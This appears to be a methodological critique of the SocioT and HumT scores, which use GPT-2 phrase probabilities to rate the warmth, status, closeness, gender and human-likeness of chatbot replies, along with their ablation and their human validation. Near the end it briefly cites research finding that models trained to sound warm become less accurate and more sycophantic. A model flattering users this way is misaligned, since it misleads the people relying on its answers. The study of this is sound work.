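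| Gender | Analytic style, articles and other determiners, long words, long sentences, more words, culture, power | "I", "you" and other pronouns, social words, "allure" |
| Warmth | Analytic style, articles and other determiners, long words, long sentences, politics, power | "You" and other pronouns, positive tone, "allure" |
| Status | "I" and other pronouns, verbs, auxiliary verbs, thinking words, warm words, question marks | Analytic style, articles, commas, long sentences, more words, religion |

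("Allure" is LIWC's name for a group of common words such as "have" and "like".)

The status score is the clearest case of a phrase picking up something other than the trait it is meant to measure. "He asked" usually introduces a question, and question marks are among the main features of low-status text. Two of the three low-status examples in Cheng and colleagues' paper are "How do you manage your time?" and "What is cryptography?" A high-status example is "Cook the turkey and other foods in advance," an instruction that fits a speaker who gives orders but could equally come from a recipe. Similarly, "What is cryptography?" could come from a high-status speaker, such as a professor opening a lecture.

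This matters for chatbots, which often end a short reply by asking what else the user needs. The question mark could give such a reply a low status score. That score may be reasonable, since waiters and receptionists ask people what they want, and readers may hear the question as deferential. But the score can't distinguish a deferential question from one that isn't, such as a doctor's "Where does it hurt?"

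The pairs also seem to have failed to control for a less obvious topic, religion. "Commanded" and "proclaimed" are both common in religious writing, where God commands and prophets proclaim, while "pleaded", "mentioned" and "asked" have no such strong association. Religious words are a leading feature of high-status text, and another of the printed examples is "Advent is a Christian season of hope and preparation".

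Other features of low-status text may be part of what low status means. Sap and colleagues cite research that links frequent use of "I" to lower standing in real hierarchies, so with a valid measure of status, low-status replies might use "I" often. They would also do so if "He pleaded" simply introduced more personal speech.

The word "dictator" may distort the warmth measure because it suggests power and politics as well as coldness. Words about politics and power both turn up in low-warmth text, and the printed examples include "This election used FPTP" (the first-past-the-post voting system), which is not obviously warm or cold. "Enemy" may add to the effect by bringing in war.

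The word "dictator" may not explain all of this. Text that scores as masculine also contains more words about power and more from LIWC's culture category, which includes politics. "Dictator" can't be the cause there, because the gender score compares only "She said" with "He said". Political writing may get a low warmth score mainly because it's impersonal. Rescoring the same texts without "idol" and "dictator" would show how much the pair contributes.

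Two absences from the table are surprising. Words about power are not a leading feature of high-status text, and the warm-word category is a leading feature of human-like, close and low-status text but not of text with a high warmth score. The table lists only the top five features for each score, so both could have ranked sixth. Positive tone is a leading feature only for warmth, which is some evidence that the warmth phrases measure what they should.

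The word "friend" is in the positive sets for both warmth and closeness, and "stranger" is in both negative sets, so some correlation between the two scores comes from the shared words. "The stranger said" is the only negative phrase for closeness, so any peculiarity of the word "stranger" affects every closeness score.

Strangers who speak are typically found in stories, which may affect the closeness score. One low-closeness example is about the Doctor and his companions travelling somewhere, and another describes a stone archway in a text-based adventure game. These two may score as distant because they sound like adventure fiction. The third, about capybaras, is the kind of impersonal text that should score as distant. Three examples are too few to settle the matter, but repeating the measurement with "The colleague said" or "The neighbour said" would be a useful check.

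The closeness phrases also change "My" to "The". "My husband said" implies that someone is telling a story from their own life, so it may favour text with "I" and "my" in it. High-closeness text does contain more uses of "I", but so does feminine text, even though the gender phrases don't include "My". The word-category results therefore can't isolate the effect of "My". Scoring the same texts with "My friend said" and "The friend said" would test it directly, because only the first word differs.

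The status phrases all begin with "He". Using the same pronoun within a pair makes sense, because changing it would mix gender with status. In the 772 film scripts that Sap and colleagues analysed, male characters were the subjects of verbs that confer power more often than female characters were, so GPT-2 may well associate commanding with men. The drawback of using only "He" is that the score describes the status of male speakers. A text that sounds like a powerful woman might fit "She commanded" well but "He commanded" only moderately. Repeating the score with "She" and averaging the two would correct this.

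The most general difference in the table is in style. Long, formal sentences with many articles go with low scores for human-like tone, closeness, femininity and warmth, and with high scores for status. Chatty sentences with many pronouns show the opposite pattern. No single phrase can explain this, because each score uses different phrases. Either conversational style gives all these impressions, or the phrase sets partly measure the same thing, which is whether a text sounds like speech.

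### What happened with earlier paired sentences

Researchers who measure bias in language models have had similar trouble with matched pairs. CrowS-Pairs, published in 2020, contains 1,508 pairs of sentences that should differ only in the social group they mention. A model counts as biased if it assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in most pairs. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined CrowS-Pairs and three other benchmarks and found many faulty items. Some pairs changed several things at once, while others compared a group with something that wasn't its counterpart, contained grammatical errors or expressed no recognisable stereotype.

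Invented examples show the main faults. "The poor woman was late" and "The rich man was late" differ in both wealth and gender, so it is impossible to tell which difference caused a preference for either sentence. "My Nigerian neighbour was late" and "My tall neighbour was late" compare a nationality with a height. "Idol" and "dictator" have a milder form of the first fault, since they differ in political power as well as warmth, and so do "My friend" and "The stranger".

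SocioT uses the same few phrases for every text, so a faulty pair shifts the scores of all texts of a certain kind in the same direction, and scoring more texts doesn't correct this. In a benchmark of 1,508 pairs, by contrast, a faulty pair spoils only one item, and unrelated faults may partly cancel. Comparing replies to the same prompt, as Cheng and colleagues do when they study users' preferences, removes much of the effect of topic but not the effect of question marks, because one reply may end in a question while another doesn't.

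Névéol, Dupont and colleagues (2022) later revised CrowS-Pairs sentence pairs that differed in more than the intended respect, while translating the English dataset for *French CrowS-Pairs*. For *BBQ*, a benchmark of questions about short scenarios, Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2022) wrote the scenarios by hand, tied each to a documented stereotype, and had people check them. They also swapped the groups' places and asked each question in opposite forms, such as who is bad at maths and who is good at it. These variations help reveal when a model just prefers one name or whichever person comes first.

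That kind of balancing would suit SocioT well. A researcher can include the unwanted difference in both the positive and the negative set instead of searching for two words with identical associations. If "My", "The", "He" and "She" each appear in both sets, their effects largely cancel when the program averages the logarithms.

### Building a new pair

A researcher who wants to replace "He demanded" and "He asked" with a pair that doesn't separate commands from questions could start with "demanded" and "implored", the contrast Sap and colleagues use to explain their list. The following steps would test that pair.

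1. Write down what should stay the same. In both phrases, a man wants another person to do something, and only his standing relative to that person should change.

2. Compare the phrases word by word. Both consist of "He" and a verb in the past tense, so there is no change of pronoun or of "My" to "The".

3. Read a hundred or so quotations that follow each phrase in ordinary text. This is where "demanded" runs into trouble. Novelists often use it for angry questions ("Where have you been?" he demanded), while "implored" mostly introduces requests. The new pair could push questions towards high status, which is the old fault in reverse. "Ordered" is a better choice.

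4. Check how common the phrases are and how many tokens GPT-2 needs for each. "Implored" is rare and rather literary, so "begged" is probably safer. The candidate pair is now "He ordered" and "He begged".

5. Ask people to rate the two speakers on the other dimensions. They will probably find the man who begs more emotional and the man who orders colder. Some of that is unavoidable, given that people tend to see high-status groups as cold, but the researcher should report the size of the gap. If it's larger than the gap in status, the pair measures the wrong thing.

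6. Repeat the score with "She ordered" and "She begged", and average the results.

7. Score texts that differ in form or topic but not in rank, and do this before looking at the data of interest. "What is cryptography?" and "Cryptography is the study of secret codes" make a good test, as do two plain statements about religion and gardening. If the question still scores far below the definition, the new pair has the same fault as "demanded" and "asked", and the researcher should look for another.

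## What removing phrases can and cannot test

Cheng and colleagues checked their choice of phrases with an ablation, which means removing part of a method to see whether the results change. They report that removing individual phrases and pairs of phrases did not affect their results. The paper describes the ablation in one sentence, without a table or chart, so readers can't tell which results the team checked or how closely the new results matched the old ones.

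The usual procedure for such a check is leave-one-out. For warmth, a researcher scores every text with all eight phrases, scores every text again without "The friend said", and compares the two lists of scores. The researcher then restores "The friend said", drops "The lover said", and does the same for each remaining phrase. A researcher can also remove phrases in pairs, such as "mentor" and "examiner", which keeps the two sets equal in size.

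Recomputing the warmth score with phrases removed doesn't require running GPT-2 again if the program has stored the eight log probabilities for each text. There are 15 ways to choose one or more of the four warm phrases and 15 ways to choose one or more of the four cold ones, so a researcher could compute all 225 versions of the score from those eight values and publish the full spread.

### What "no change" could mean

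The loosest meaning is that a finding keeps its sign. In PRISM, for example, the preferred replies would still have the lower mean HumT. A large dataset can easily meet this standard even when individual scores get worse. If removing a phrase adds random error to every text's score, the error averages out over thousands of replies, and the difference between the two groups barely changes.

A stricter meaning is that the texts stay in the same order. Cheng and colleagues reported this kind of result for AnthroScore, the earlier measure that compares pronouns in a blank. When they removed any one pronoun from their lists, the rank correlation between the new and original scores was above 0.86. They also found the same trends after leaving out sentences with reporting verbs. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, about one pair of sentences in six still changes order at a correlation of 0.86.

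"No change" could also refer to the correlations between scores, which can shift even when each score ranks the texts much as before. The most informative test would be to remove "friend" and "stranger" from the warmth score, since the closeness score also uses them, and measure how far the correlation between the two scores falls.

An ablation also needs evidence that it could have detected a problem. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) measured how strongly ten open models preferred stereotyped sentences to their opposites, on a scale from 0 to 1, and tested whether the preference changed when the sentences were in another language. To find out what the test could detect, Kumar added artificial shifts of known size to the data. The test caught a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%. SocioT's ablation could be checked in a similar way by replacing a phrase in the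 warm set, such as "The friend said", with a deliberately bad one, such as "The thief said". If the results don't change, the ablation can't detect a bad phrase.

### Scores with nothing to remove

The gender score has one phrase on each side, so removing either leaves nothing to compare, and the ablation can't have tested it. For HumT, a researcher can remove "He said" or "She said" but has to keep "It said". For closeness, a researcher can remove any of the six positive phrases but has to keep "The stranger said". Only warmth and status allow a phrase to be removed from either side.

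Removing phrases does not test some of the most important ones, such as "It said", which is half of every HumT comparison. In news writing, "It said" often introduces a statement from a company or a ministry ("It said profits had fallen"). If GPT-2 has learned this pattern, a low HumT score partly means that a text sounds like a press statement, and removing "He said" would not reveal that.

Leave-one-out also misses any fault that all the phrases in a set share, such as the "My" in every positive closeness phrase or the "He" in every status phrase.

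### Common phrases outweigh rare ones

The ablation is easier to pass because the published formula gives common phrases more weight. Suppose one text has these invented relative probabilities: 20 with "friend", 3 with "lover", 1 with "mentor" and 1 with "idol" on the warm side; 10 with "stranger", 4 with "enemy", 0.5 with "examiner" and 0.5 with "dictator" on the cold side. The table gives the warmth score after different removals, first from the published formula and then from a version that averages the logarithms in each set (without dividing by the number of tokens).

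| Removed | Score from sums | Score from averaged logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| "idol" | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| "mentor" and "examiner" | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| "friend" and "stranger" | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| "friend" | −1.10 | −0.21 |

With sums, "friend" supplies 20 of the 25 points on the warm side. Removing "idol" hardly changes the total, and this would be true even if "idol" were a terrible choice of word. Someone who removed the phrases one at a time would find several that make little difference and might conclude that the set is robust, when most of its phrases add little to the total.

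Averaging logarithms gives every phrase the same weight, so removing one changes the score much more. A large part of that change is the same for every text, though. "Idol" is a rare word that lowers the warm average, so removing it raises every score. Some scores go from negative to positive, but the order of the texts stays much the same. Removing a whole pair avoids most of this shift because it removes both rare words.

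The one-sentence report is therefore weak evidence if the program adds probabilities, as the formula does. It is better evidence if the program averages logarithms, which the published scores suggest it does.

### Replacing the phrases

A harder test is to rebuild the score from different words. For warmth, a researcher might pair "The companion said" with "The rival said" and add a few other pairs absent from the original sets. If both versions measure warmth, they should rank texts in nearly the same order. If the new warmth score agreed no better with the old warmth score than with the closeness score, that would count against the measure.

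Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*. They used 94 pairs of gendered words to measure how strongly masked language models linked personality and character traits with men or women, then repeated the measurement on one model, BERT-large, with only seven common pairs such as "daughter" and "son". All nine traits leaned toward the same gender as before, but most scores shrank. The score for empathy fell from 0.99 to 0.39 and the score for extroversion from 0.71 to 0.11, while openness barely changed.

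Adding "The woman said" and "The man said", or "My mother said" and "My father said", to SocioT's gender score would show how much of the score comes from the two pronouns. It would also provide enough phrases for a leave-one-out test.

### Changing the words around the speaker

A researcher can also keep the speakers and change the rest of the phrase. For example, "The friend said" could become "A friend said" or "The friend replied", and "The stranger said" would change in the same way. The contrast between the speakers is the same, so the scores should be similar. If the preferred replies in PRISM had a lower mean HumT than the other replies with "said" but a higher one with "replied", the finding would depend on the choice of verb.

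Earlier research has shown that changes this small can matter. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) named the choice of template sentences as one of the main factors to examine when bias measures disagree. A template is a sentence with slots, such as "[person] is [trait]". In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022), Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh slightly edited templates from earlier studies, keeping the meaning similar. With "[person] is [trait]", a masked model linked about 21% of negative traits more strongly with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised this to 71%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 3%. In a separate test of sentiment classifiers, 13 of 40 edited templates changed the conclusion about whether the classifier was biased, or in which direction.

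Those percentages may exaggerate the problem, because they count how many traits fall on each side of zero. If most scores are close to zero, a small shift can move many traits across. Shrestha and colleagues reported the size of the scores instead, and still found large differences. Templates containing the word "personality" showed almost no gender bias in BERT-large, while templates without it gave scores 1.6 to 4.8 times as high as the full set of six templates.

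More recent results are mixed. Kumar reworded 362 English test items, mostly by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. The models' average scores moved by about 0.008, roughly what chance would produce with that many items. Scores on individual items were much less stable. Their correlation before and after rewording was only 0.48, and the models chose the same sentence of the pair about 70% of the time. Scores were more stable for items that had first been translated into Hindi or Spanish, where rewording within the language gave correlations above 0.8.

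Studies that put questions to chatbots have found something similar. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), using five equivalent wordings of a question changed the outcome at least once for 17% of model-statement pairs. Part of that is ordinary randomness, since the figure was 10.5% with three wordings and 6.3% with three repeats of the same wording. The ranking of the models mostly stayed the same. It changed more in *BanglaBBQ* (2026), where every bias score stayed positive under three wordings but one of the three models went from least biased to most biased.

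Rewording can also change the size of an effect without changing its direction. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that measured separations between demographic groups were about half as large with natural paraphrases as with fixed templates. For age in the smallest GPT-2, the separation fell from 18.8 to 7.6. That study examined the models' internal activity rather than the probability of a text, so the factor of two may not apply to SocioT.

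Most of these studies reworded a whole sentence or question. With SocioT, the text stays fixed and only the two or three words before it would change, which may make its scores steadier. But the largest swings that Seshadri and colleagues found came from changing one verb. Rewording the phrases will probably change SocioT's averages over thousands of replies less than its score for any single reply. The warmth score would therefore be much less reliable in an app that flags individual messages than in a study that compares two chatbots.

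Kumar's "noise floor", the size of the gap that appears when only the wording changes, would quantify this. A researcher could compute the PRISM gap in HumT, which is about 0.04, with ten different verbs and determiners. If the gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.05, the finding would hold across wordings, whereas a range of −0.02 to 0.08 would mean that it depended on the original choice of words.

### Blank texts and equal lengths

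A researcher can measure how much the phrases themselves add to the score by scoring a text with no content, such as "N/A" or a row of dashes, and can then subtract the result from every other score. Shrestha and colleagues made a similar correction for masked models. They tested how strongly a model associates "lady" with empathy by hiding "lady" in "The lady is known for her empathy" and recording the probability the model gave to that word. They then hid "empathy" as well and divided the first probability of "lady" by the new one. The ratio shows how much the trait changes the model's existing tendency to predict "lady".

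If this baseline depended heavily on the choice of blank text, that would count against SocioT. For example, if "N/A" gave a warmth baseline of 0.02 and a row of dashes gave 0.10, there would be no good reason to call either of them neutral.

The added words can also favour one kind of text over another. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) adapted AnthroScore, which requires hiding one word in each sentence, to score chatbot replies. Where a sentence had no "I" or similar pronoun, the program put "The" and a blank in front of it. This made "it" more probable whatever the sentence was about, because "it" has grammatical uses that "he" and "she" lack. The program made this addition to 99% of the sentences in replies written under instructions to sound less human, so the method itself lowered the scores of the group that was supposed to score low. SocioT avoids that problem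 by putting its phrases in front of every text, but a phrase can still suit some sentence types better than others. Scoring a plain question, a list and a definition as extra baselines would show how much this affects the scores.

Length needs its own check, even if the program averages over tokens. *Under the Influence* (2026) explains that averaging only replaces a bias towards shorter strings with one that depends on how the tokenizer splits the words. That bias can be large. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025), strings of characters had an average log probability of −7.72 when the tokenizer had a single token for them and an estimated −10.60 when it did not, so they were about 18 times as likely with a single token. In SocioT, only the splitting of the phrases matters. A difference of 2.88 in one phrase, spread over 72 tokens, would come to 0.04 per token, which is as large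 as the PRISM gap, although it would cancel between two groups of replies of the same length.

The direct test is to compare preferred and less preferred replies that have the same number of tokens. If the gap disappears, length explained the original result. A second test is to cut the texts at 100, 200 and 300 characters and compare the rankings. Some change is expected, but if the ranking at 100 characters were only weakly correlated with the ranking at 300, the score would depend on an arbitrary choice of cutoff.

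### Should a newer model replace GPT-2?

Changing the scoring model tests every phrase at once, including the ones that leave-one-out can't remove. Results from masked models give some reason to worry that this change could reverse a finding. Shrestha and colleagues used the same templates on BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which are almost the same size and were released within about a year of each other. BERT-large linked all nine traits more strongly with men, and RoBERTa-large linked all nine more strongly with women, though a few of the differences were negligible. If changing the scoring model similarly reversed which of two chatbots scored as warmer, the ranking would reflect the scoring model rather than the chatbots.

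Models agree much more closely when researchers ask them directly about warmth and competence. In *SCoUT*, Wu, Li and Xue (2026) had models compare 98 social groups two at a time and choose the warmer or more competent one. When the prompt told the models to reason first, the average rank correlation between models was 0.92 for warmth and 0.97 for competence. But a forced choice between "doctors" and "criminals" is easier and more explicit than the task in SocioT. A similar rank correlation between GPT-2 and a newer model, computed on the same replies, would be simple to report.

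A newer model is worth trying. GPT-2's training text comes from before 2019, so it contains almost no modern chatbot replies and no slang from the past several years. A larger model is also better at connecting a phrase with words that come 50 tokens later, and a researcher could choose one trained on more varieties of English.

The amount of computing need not be much higher. Cheng and colleagues ran their model 100 times per text, and each dataset of up to 100,000 texts took less than ten hours on one graphics processor. If they used the smallest GPT-2, one run of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about as much computing as 65 of their runs.

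Newer models don't necessarily match human readers better. Psycholinguists compare the words to which a model gives low probability with the words that slow people down. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that the match improves as models train on more text, but only up to about 2 billion tokens. After that, models become too good at predicting rare constructions. Conversely, *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) found that adjusting a model to predict reading times better made it worse at predicting the next word. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) suggests that taking the probabilities from a model's earlier layers instead of its last might help. These studies all concern reading speed, which may have little to do with how warm someone finds a phrase like "Happy to help!"

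Using a newer model could also distort HumT scores, because people have quoted chatbots widely on the web since late 2022. That text probably includes many friendly, chatty sentences after "it said", where "it" was ChatGPT. A model trained on those quotes would make "Happy to help!" more likely after "It said", so the sentence's HumT score would fall even though it sounds the same as before. GPT-2 avoids this problem because it was trained before these quotes appeared.

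Chat-tuned models are trained to answer a user, and they may assign a typical assistant's reply such a high probability that the phrase in front of it makes little difference. Researchers can still use them to score plain text by leaving out the special formatting that marks a conversation, as Kumar did with ten such models. They can instead ask the model how warm the speaker sounds, but then the wording of the question matters again. When *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked models to rate places, GPT-6 Luna refused 10% of questions about intelligence under the original wording and 61% when the rating scale was reversed.

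It is probably best to keep GPT-2, so that new scores remain comparable with published ones, and to add a recent open model that has not been tuned for chat. Findings that hold under both are much safer than findings from either alone. If the two models score different groups of replies as warmer, the researcher can't tell which is right from the models' age and size, and has to ask people to read the replies.

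## How well the scores agree with human judgement

Cheng and colleagues had four students label 600 texts each that GPT-2 had scored. For HumT and each of the four SocioT scores, the students read 60 model outputs and 60 texts from C4, a large collection of web text. The team drew the texts from across the range of the score in question.

The students chose which of two sources a text seemed more likely to come from, such as "humanlike entity" and "non-humanlike entity", or "feminine person" and "masculine person", with no option for "neither". Some of the texts on the published part of the form break off mid-word after about 300 characters, so the students apparently read the same opening that GPT-2 scored. That makes the comparison fair, but it can't test the formula's assumption that the opening determines how a reader perceives the whole reply.

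### How far the students agreed

If two people tick one of two boxes at random, they will agree about half the time. Fleiss' kappa, the measure of agreement in this study, corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of student annotators who gave a text the same label, averaged over all texts. When the two labels are equally common, chance agreement is 0.5. A kappa of 0.6 then means two students agreed on 80% of texts, since (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 0.4 means they agreed on 70%.

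Kappa was above 0.6 for human-likeness and closeness and above 0.4 for warmth and gender, on both model outputs and web text. For status it was above 0.4 on model outputs but only "fair" on web text, which by convention means between 0.2 and 0.4. If the labels were evenly split, a kappa in that range would mean agreement on 60% to 70% of texts. Cheng and colleagues say that these judgements are subjective, and that the agreement they found matches or exceeds what researchers expect when readers infer things about a speaker.

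The team then gave each text the label that most of the four students had chosen. The paper doesn't explain how the team handled two-two ties, which may have been common. For example, if the students were unanimous on 27 of 60 texts, split three to one on 24 and tied on 9, kappa would be 0.4 (again with evenly split labels). Dropping the ties would remove the hardest texts and make the score look better than it is.

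### The two tests

For each set of texts, the team used a t-test to check whether texts with the positive label (human-like, close, warm, feminine or high-status) had a higher mean score than the others, and a chi-square test to check whether the labels matched the sign of the score. Each p-value below is the probability of a result at least this strong if scores and labels were unrelated.

| Score | Kappa | Difference in means (t-test) | Sign and label (chi-square) |
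|---|---|---|---|
| HumT | Above 0.6 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Closeness | Above 0.6 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Warmth | Above 0.4 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Gender | Above 0.4 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.001 (model outputs), 0.006 (web text) |
| Status | Above 0.4 (model outputs), fair (web text) | p < 0.01 (model outputs), < 0.001 (web text) | p = 0.014 (both) |

All ten results pass the usual threshold of 0.05, but running ten sign tests makes it more likely that at least one would pass by chance. The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, would lower the threshold to 0.005, and both status results and the gender result on web text would then fail. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would keep all ten at the 0.05 level.

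Gender did well on the t-test but less well on the sign test, which could happen if zero is the wrong cutoff between masculine and feminine. In the paper's plot of gender scores against labels, the score axis runs from −0.4 to 0.1, so zero is near the top. A text could easily score higher than most others and be labelled "feminine" by the students, yet still have a negative score, which counts as masculine. If so, the score ranks texts by gender better than its sign classifies them.

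### From significance to accuracy

A low p-value is evidence that a score and a set of labels are related, but it doesn't show how often the score is right. With enough texts, almost any difference is statistically significant. Suppose each label has 10,000 texts and the mean scores differ by a twentieth of a standard deviation. The p-value would be below 0.001, but a text with the positive label would outscore one with the negative label only 51% of the time.

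Cohen's d is more informative, because it gives the difference between two means in standard deviations and doesn't grow with the number of texts. The smallest d in the study was 0.78. To turn this into a percentage, assume that the scores under each label follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the means are 0.78 apart. Now pick one text at random from each group and subtract the lower group's score from the higher group's. On average the result is 0.78, and its standard deviation is √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41. The probability that the result is above zero is

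Φ(0.78 / √2) = Φ(0.55) ≈ 0.71

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A positively labelled text therefore outscores a negatively labelled one about 71% of the time. Tossing a coin would get 50%.

The smallest effect, a d of 0.78, is probably for status on model outputs, though the paper doesn't name the dimension. With 60 texts split evenly between the labels, that d gives a p-value of about 0.004, and status on model outputs is the only t-test in the table with a p-value that isn't below 0.001. To get below 0.001 at that sample size, the other tests need a d of at least about 0.9, which corresponds to about a 74% chance that two texts with different labels are scored in the right order.

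Sorting single texts into two groups is harder than comparing a pair. With a d of 0.78 and groups of equal size, the best possible dividing line puts about 65% of texts on the correct side. The sign test gives a similar figure for status. For 60 texts, a p-value of 0.014 corresponds to a chi-square statistic of about 6.0. If labels and signs are both evenly split, the share of texts on which they match is

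(1 + √(6.0 / 60)) / 2 ≈ 0.66

or about 40 texts out of 60. The same calculation gives 68% for gender on web text, 71% for gender on model outputs, and more than 71% for HumT, closeness and warmth. These are reconstructions, and uneven splits would change them.

Two-thirds agreement is a respectable result for status, since the students themselves may have agreed on only 60% to 70% of the web texts, and no score can match people's judgements much better than people match each other's. This is accurate enough to compare the averages of two large groups of replies, provided the errors are unrelated to the difference between the groups, but not to judge a single message.

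The team had both the labels and the scores, so they could have published the accuracy figures directly. Ayad and Mitra, who used HumT and two of the SocioT scores on advice about quarrels, published such a figure for another measure in their study. They had a language model judge whether each reply gave the moral verdict the user had asked for, and reported that it matched the human labels 87% of the time. The kappa between their two human annotators was 0.45, so the 87% figure depends on disputed labels, which they settled by favouring one label, "Full Compliance".

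### The choice of texts

Sampling texts from across the range of a score helps because most chatbot replies probably have middling scores. A purely random sample of 60 might contain only two or three that sound cold, and the annotators would spend nearly all their time on texts that are hard to tell apart.

The drawback is that a sample with many extreme texts makes the score look more accurate than it would be on ordinary replies, because extreme texts are easy to judge. Anyone can hear the difference in warmth between "Hello! I love you too" and a sentence about voting systems. Suppose warmth scores in ordinary replies follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.4 with how warm readers find the replies. If a researcher samples evenly from three standard deviations below the mean to three above it, the scores in the sample are about 1.7 times as spread out as in the full set. The correlation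 then rises to about 0.6, if the relationship is linear with the same scatter throughout.

How much this affected SocioT depends on how the team divided the range of scores. If they ranked all the texts, cut the list into quarters and took 15 texts from each, the sample would have about the same spread as the full set, and the results would not be inflated. If they divided the range into equal intervals of score, the inflation could be as large as in the example. The paper says only that the sample was stratified by score. Publishing the sampling code would show which method they used, and weighting each text by how common its score is would correct any inflation.

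### The power analysis

Cheng and colleagues defend their sample size with a power analysis, a calculation of how many observations a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. They calculated that they needed 27 observations for an 80% chance of detecting their smallest observed effect (d = 0.78) at a significance threshold of 0.05, and concluded that their sample was more than sufficient.

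This argument is circular because a large observed effect always implies that a small sample would have been enough. If chance inflated the observed effect, the calculation will underestimate the required sample. It therefore adds no information beyond the p-values. Researchers normally do a power analysis before collecting data, using the smallest effect that would matter to them or an estimate from earlier work.

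Each sample of 60 texts was also only slightly larger than required. For a t-test between two groups, the standard calculation gives a minimum of 27 texts per group, or 54 in total. If the students gave one label to 40 texts and the other to 20, the smaller group would be below that minimum.

A confidence interval would have been more useful. With 30 texts under each label, the 95% interval around a d of 0.78 runs from about 0.25 to 1.3. If one text is drawn from each group, the chance that the positively labelled one has the higher score could be anywhere from 57% to 82%. If the true d were 0.25, a study would need about 250 texts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 60 texts were enough to show that even the weakest score is related to the labels, but too few to estimate how closely.

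### Texts with no evident gender

The students have to choose between "feminine person" and "masculine person" on the form, even when a text has no discernible gender. In the published part of the form, a fragment about football competitions and Python code for a game of Hangman are marked "masculine", while "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and the title "The Chronicles of Narnia" are marked "feminine".

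None of these texts shows who wrote it, so the ticks reflect what people associate with men and women, which is partly what the gender score is supposed to capture. People may hear "How can I assist you today?" as feminine because of its manner, but they call Python code masculine because of who they think writes programs. If GPT-2 has learned the same stereotype about programmers, the score and the students will agree on every piece of code, and that agreement will not be evidence that the score measures tone of voice.

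Forced choices can also make a score look worse than it is. Suppose 24 of the 60 texts have no detectable gender, so the students guess and the score matches their guesses half the time. If the score is correct for about 80% of the other 36, it will match 12 + 29 = 41 labels, or 68%, which is close to the reconstructed figure for gender on web text. The validation results fit both this case and one in which the score is mediocre on every text.

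A third option would separate the two cases and supply the neutral texts needed to check the zero point. The closeness and warmth labels have a milder version of the same problem. For example, the students had to call a recipe warm or cold, though it is neither.

### Annotators who knew the project

The students, who were not a random sample of readers, had training in language technology, received detailed instructions and were working on closely related research. Cheng and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the students understood the concepts and the aim was to capture dominant views in society.

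Informed annotators have an advantage with technical ideas such as "social distance", since someone who confuses it with coldness will produce useless labels. Their familiarity with the project is more of a problem. An annotator who knows that HumT compares "He said" with "It said" may start looking for whatever would follow "He said", and the labels will then agree with the score partly because the annotator has copied its method. Four students from one research community are also a poor guide to dominant views, such as what American readers in general hear as low in status. The team recruited 492 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, for another part of the same paper, so it could have run a test with outsiders.

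Cheng and colleagues also argue that their study is larger than similar ones. They cite AnthroScore, for which two authors labelled 400 sentences; Su and colleagues (2025), who had three students label 120 texts each; and Rao and colleagues (2025), who had three workers label each of 300 items. Their own study had four people label 600 texts, which is more work than any of these. But the 600 texts were split across five scores and two kinds of text, so each test used only 60 of them, whereas all 400 AnthroScore sentences tested a single measure.

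Some later research has added human ratings from outside this group. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five chatbots to sound warmer and tracked their progress with SocioT's warmth score, which they call "previously human-validated". Human raters also found the retrained models' output warmer than that of the originals.

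This agreement supports using the score to compare models, but the test was easy. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, following instructions to rewrite replies as if "someone's closest and most supportive friend" were speaking. The rewriting therefore pushed the text towards "The friend said", which is almost exactly the direction the score measures. Agreement on such a large contrast doesn't show that the score can rank two replies from the same model.

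It is also unclear which phrases the study used. The methods section of an earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) lists the warm phrases as "My friend said" and so on, with "The" only on the cold side, whereas the students' labels tested scores with "The" on both sides. This may be a slip, since another passage of the same paper has "The friend said". If not, the original validation applies to a slightly different score from the one the study used.

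### Larger sets of human ratings

Two newer resources contain many more human judgements of warmth. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) introduces W&C-Sent, a set of 1,633 pairs of a social media post and a target, which is a person or group the post mentions. Most of the posts date from 2016 or earlier and concern American politics. Hillary Clinton is the target in 617 pairs and Donald Trump in 409. Other targets include women, religious people and climate activists.

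Between four and seven annotators, all fluent English speakers recruited through Prolific, rated each pair. They scored the target's trustworthiness, sociability and competence separately, from −3 to 3, with 0 for neutral or not applicable. The team mixed in 229 sentences with known answers, and usually discarded the work of anyone who got more than a fifth of these wrong.

To check reliability, Ayesh and colleagues repeatedly split the ratings of each pair into two random halves and correlated the averages. The correlation was 0.76 for trust, 0.68 for sociability and 0.56 for competence. Agreement between individuals, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30 respectively. Agreement was lowest for competence, as it was for status among Cheng and colleagues' students. This suggests that ability and rank are harder to judge from a short text than friendliness, so the students'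 low agreement on status may have had little to do with the form or their training.

Ayesh and colleagues also report results in a way that would suit SocioT. They tested whether language models could predict the ratings, and compared each model with a program that always gives the most common rating. On trust, GPT-4o gave the exact rating 43% of the time and came within one point 91% of the time. The 91% is less impressive than it sounds because the simple program came within one point 58% of the time.

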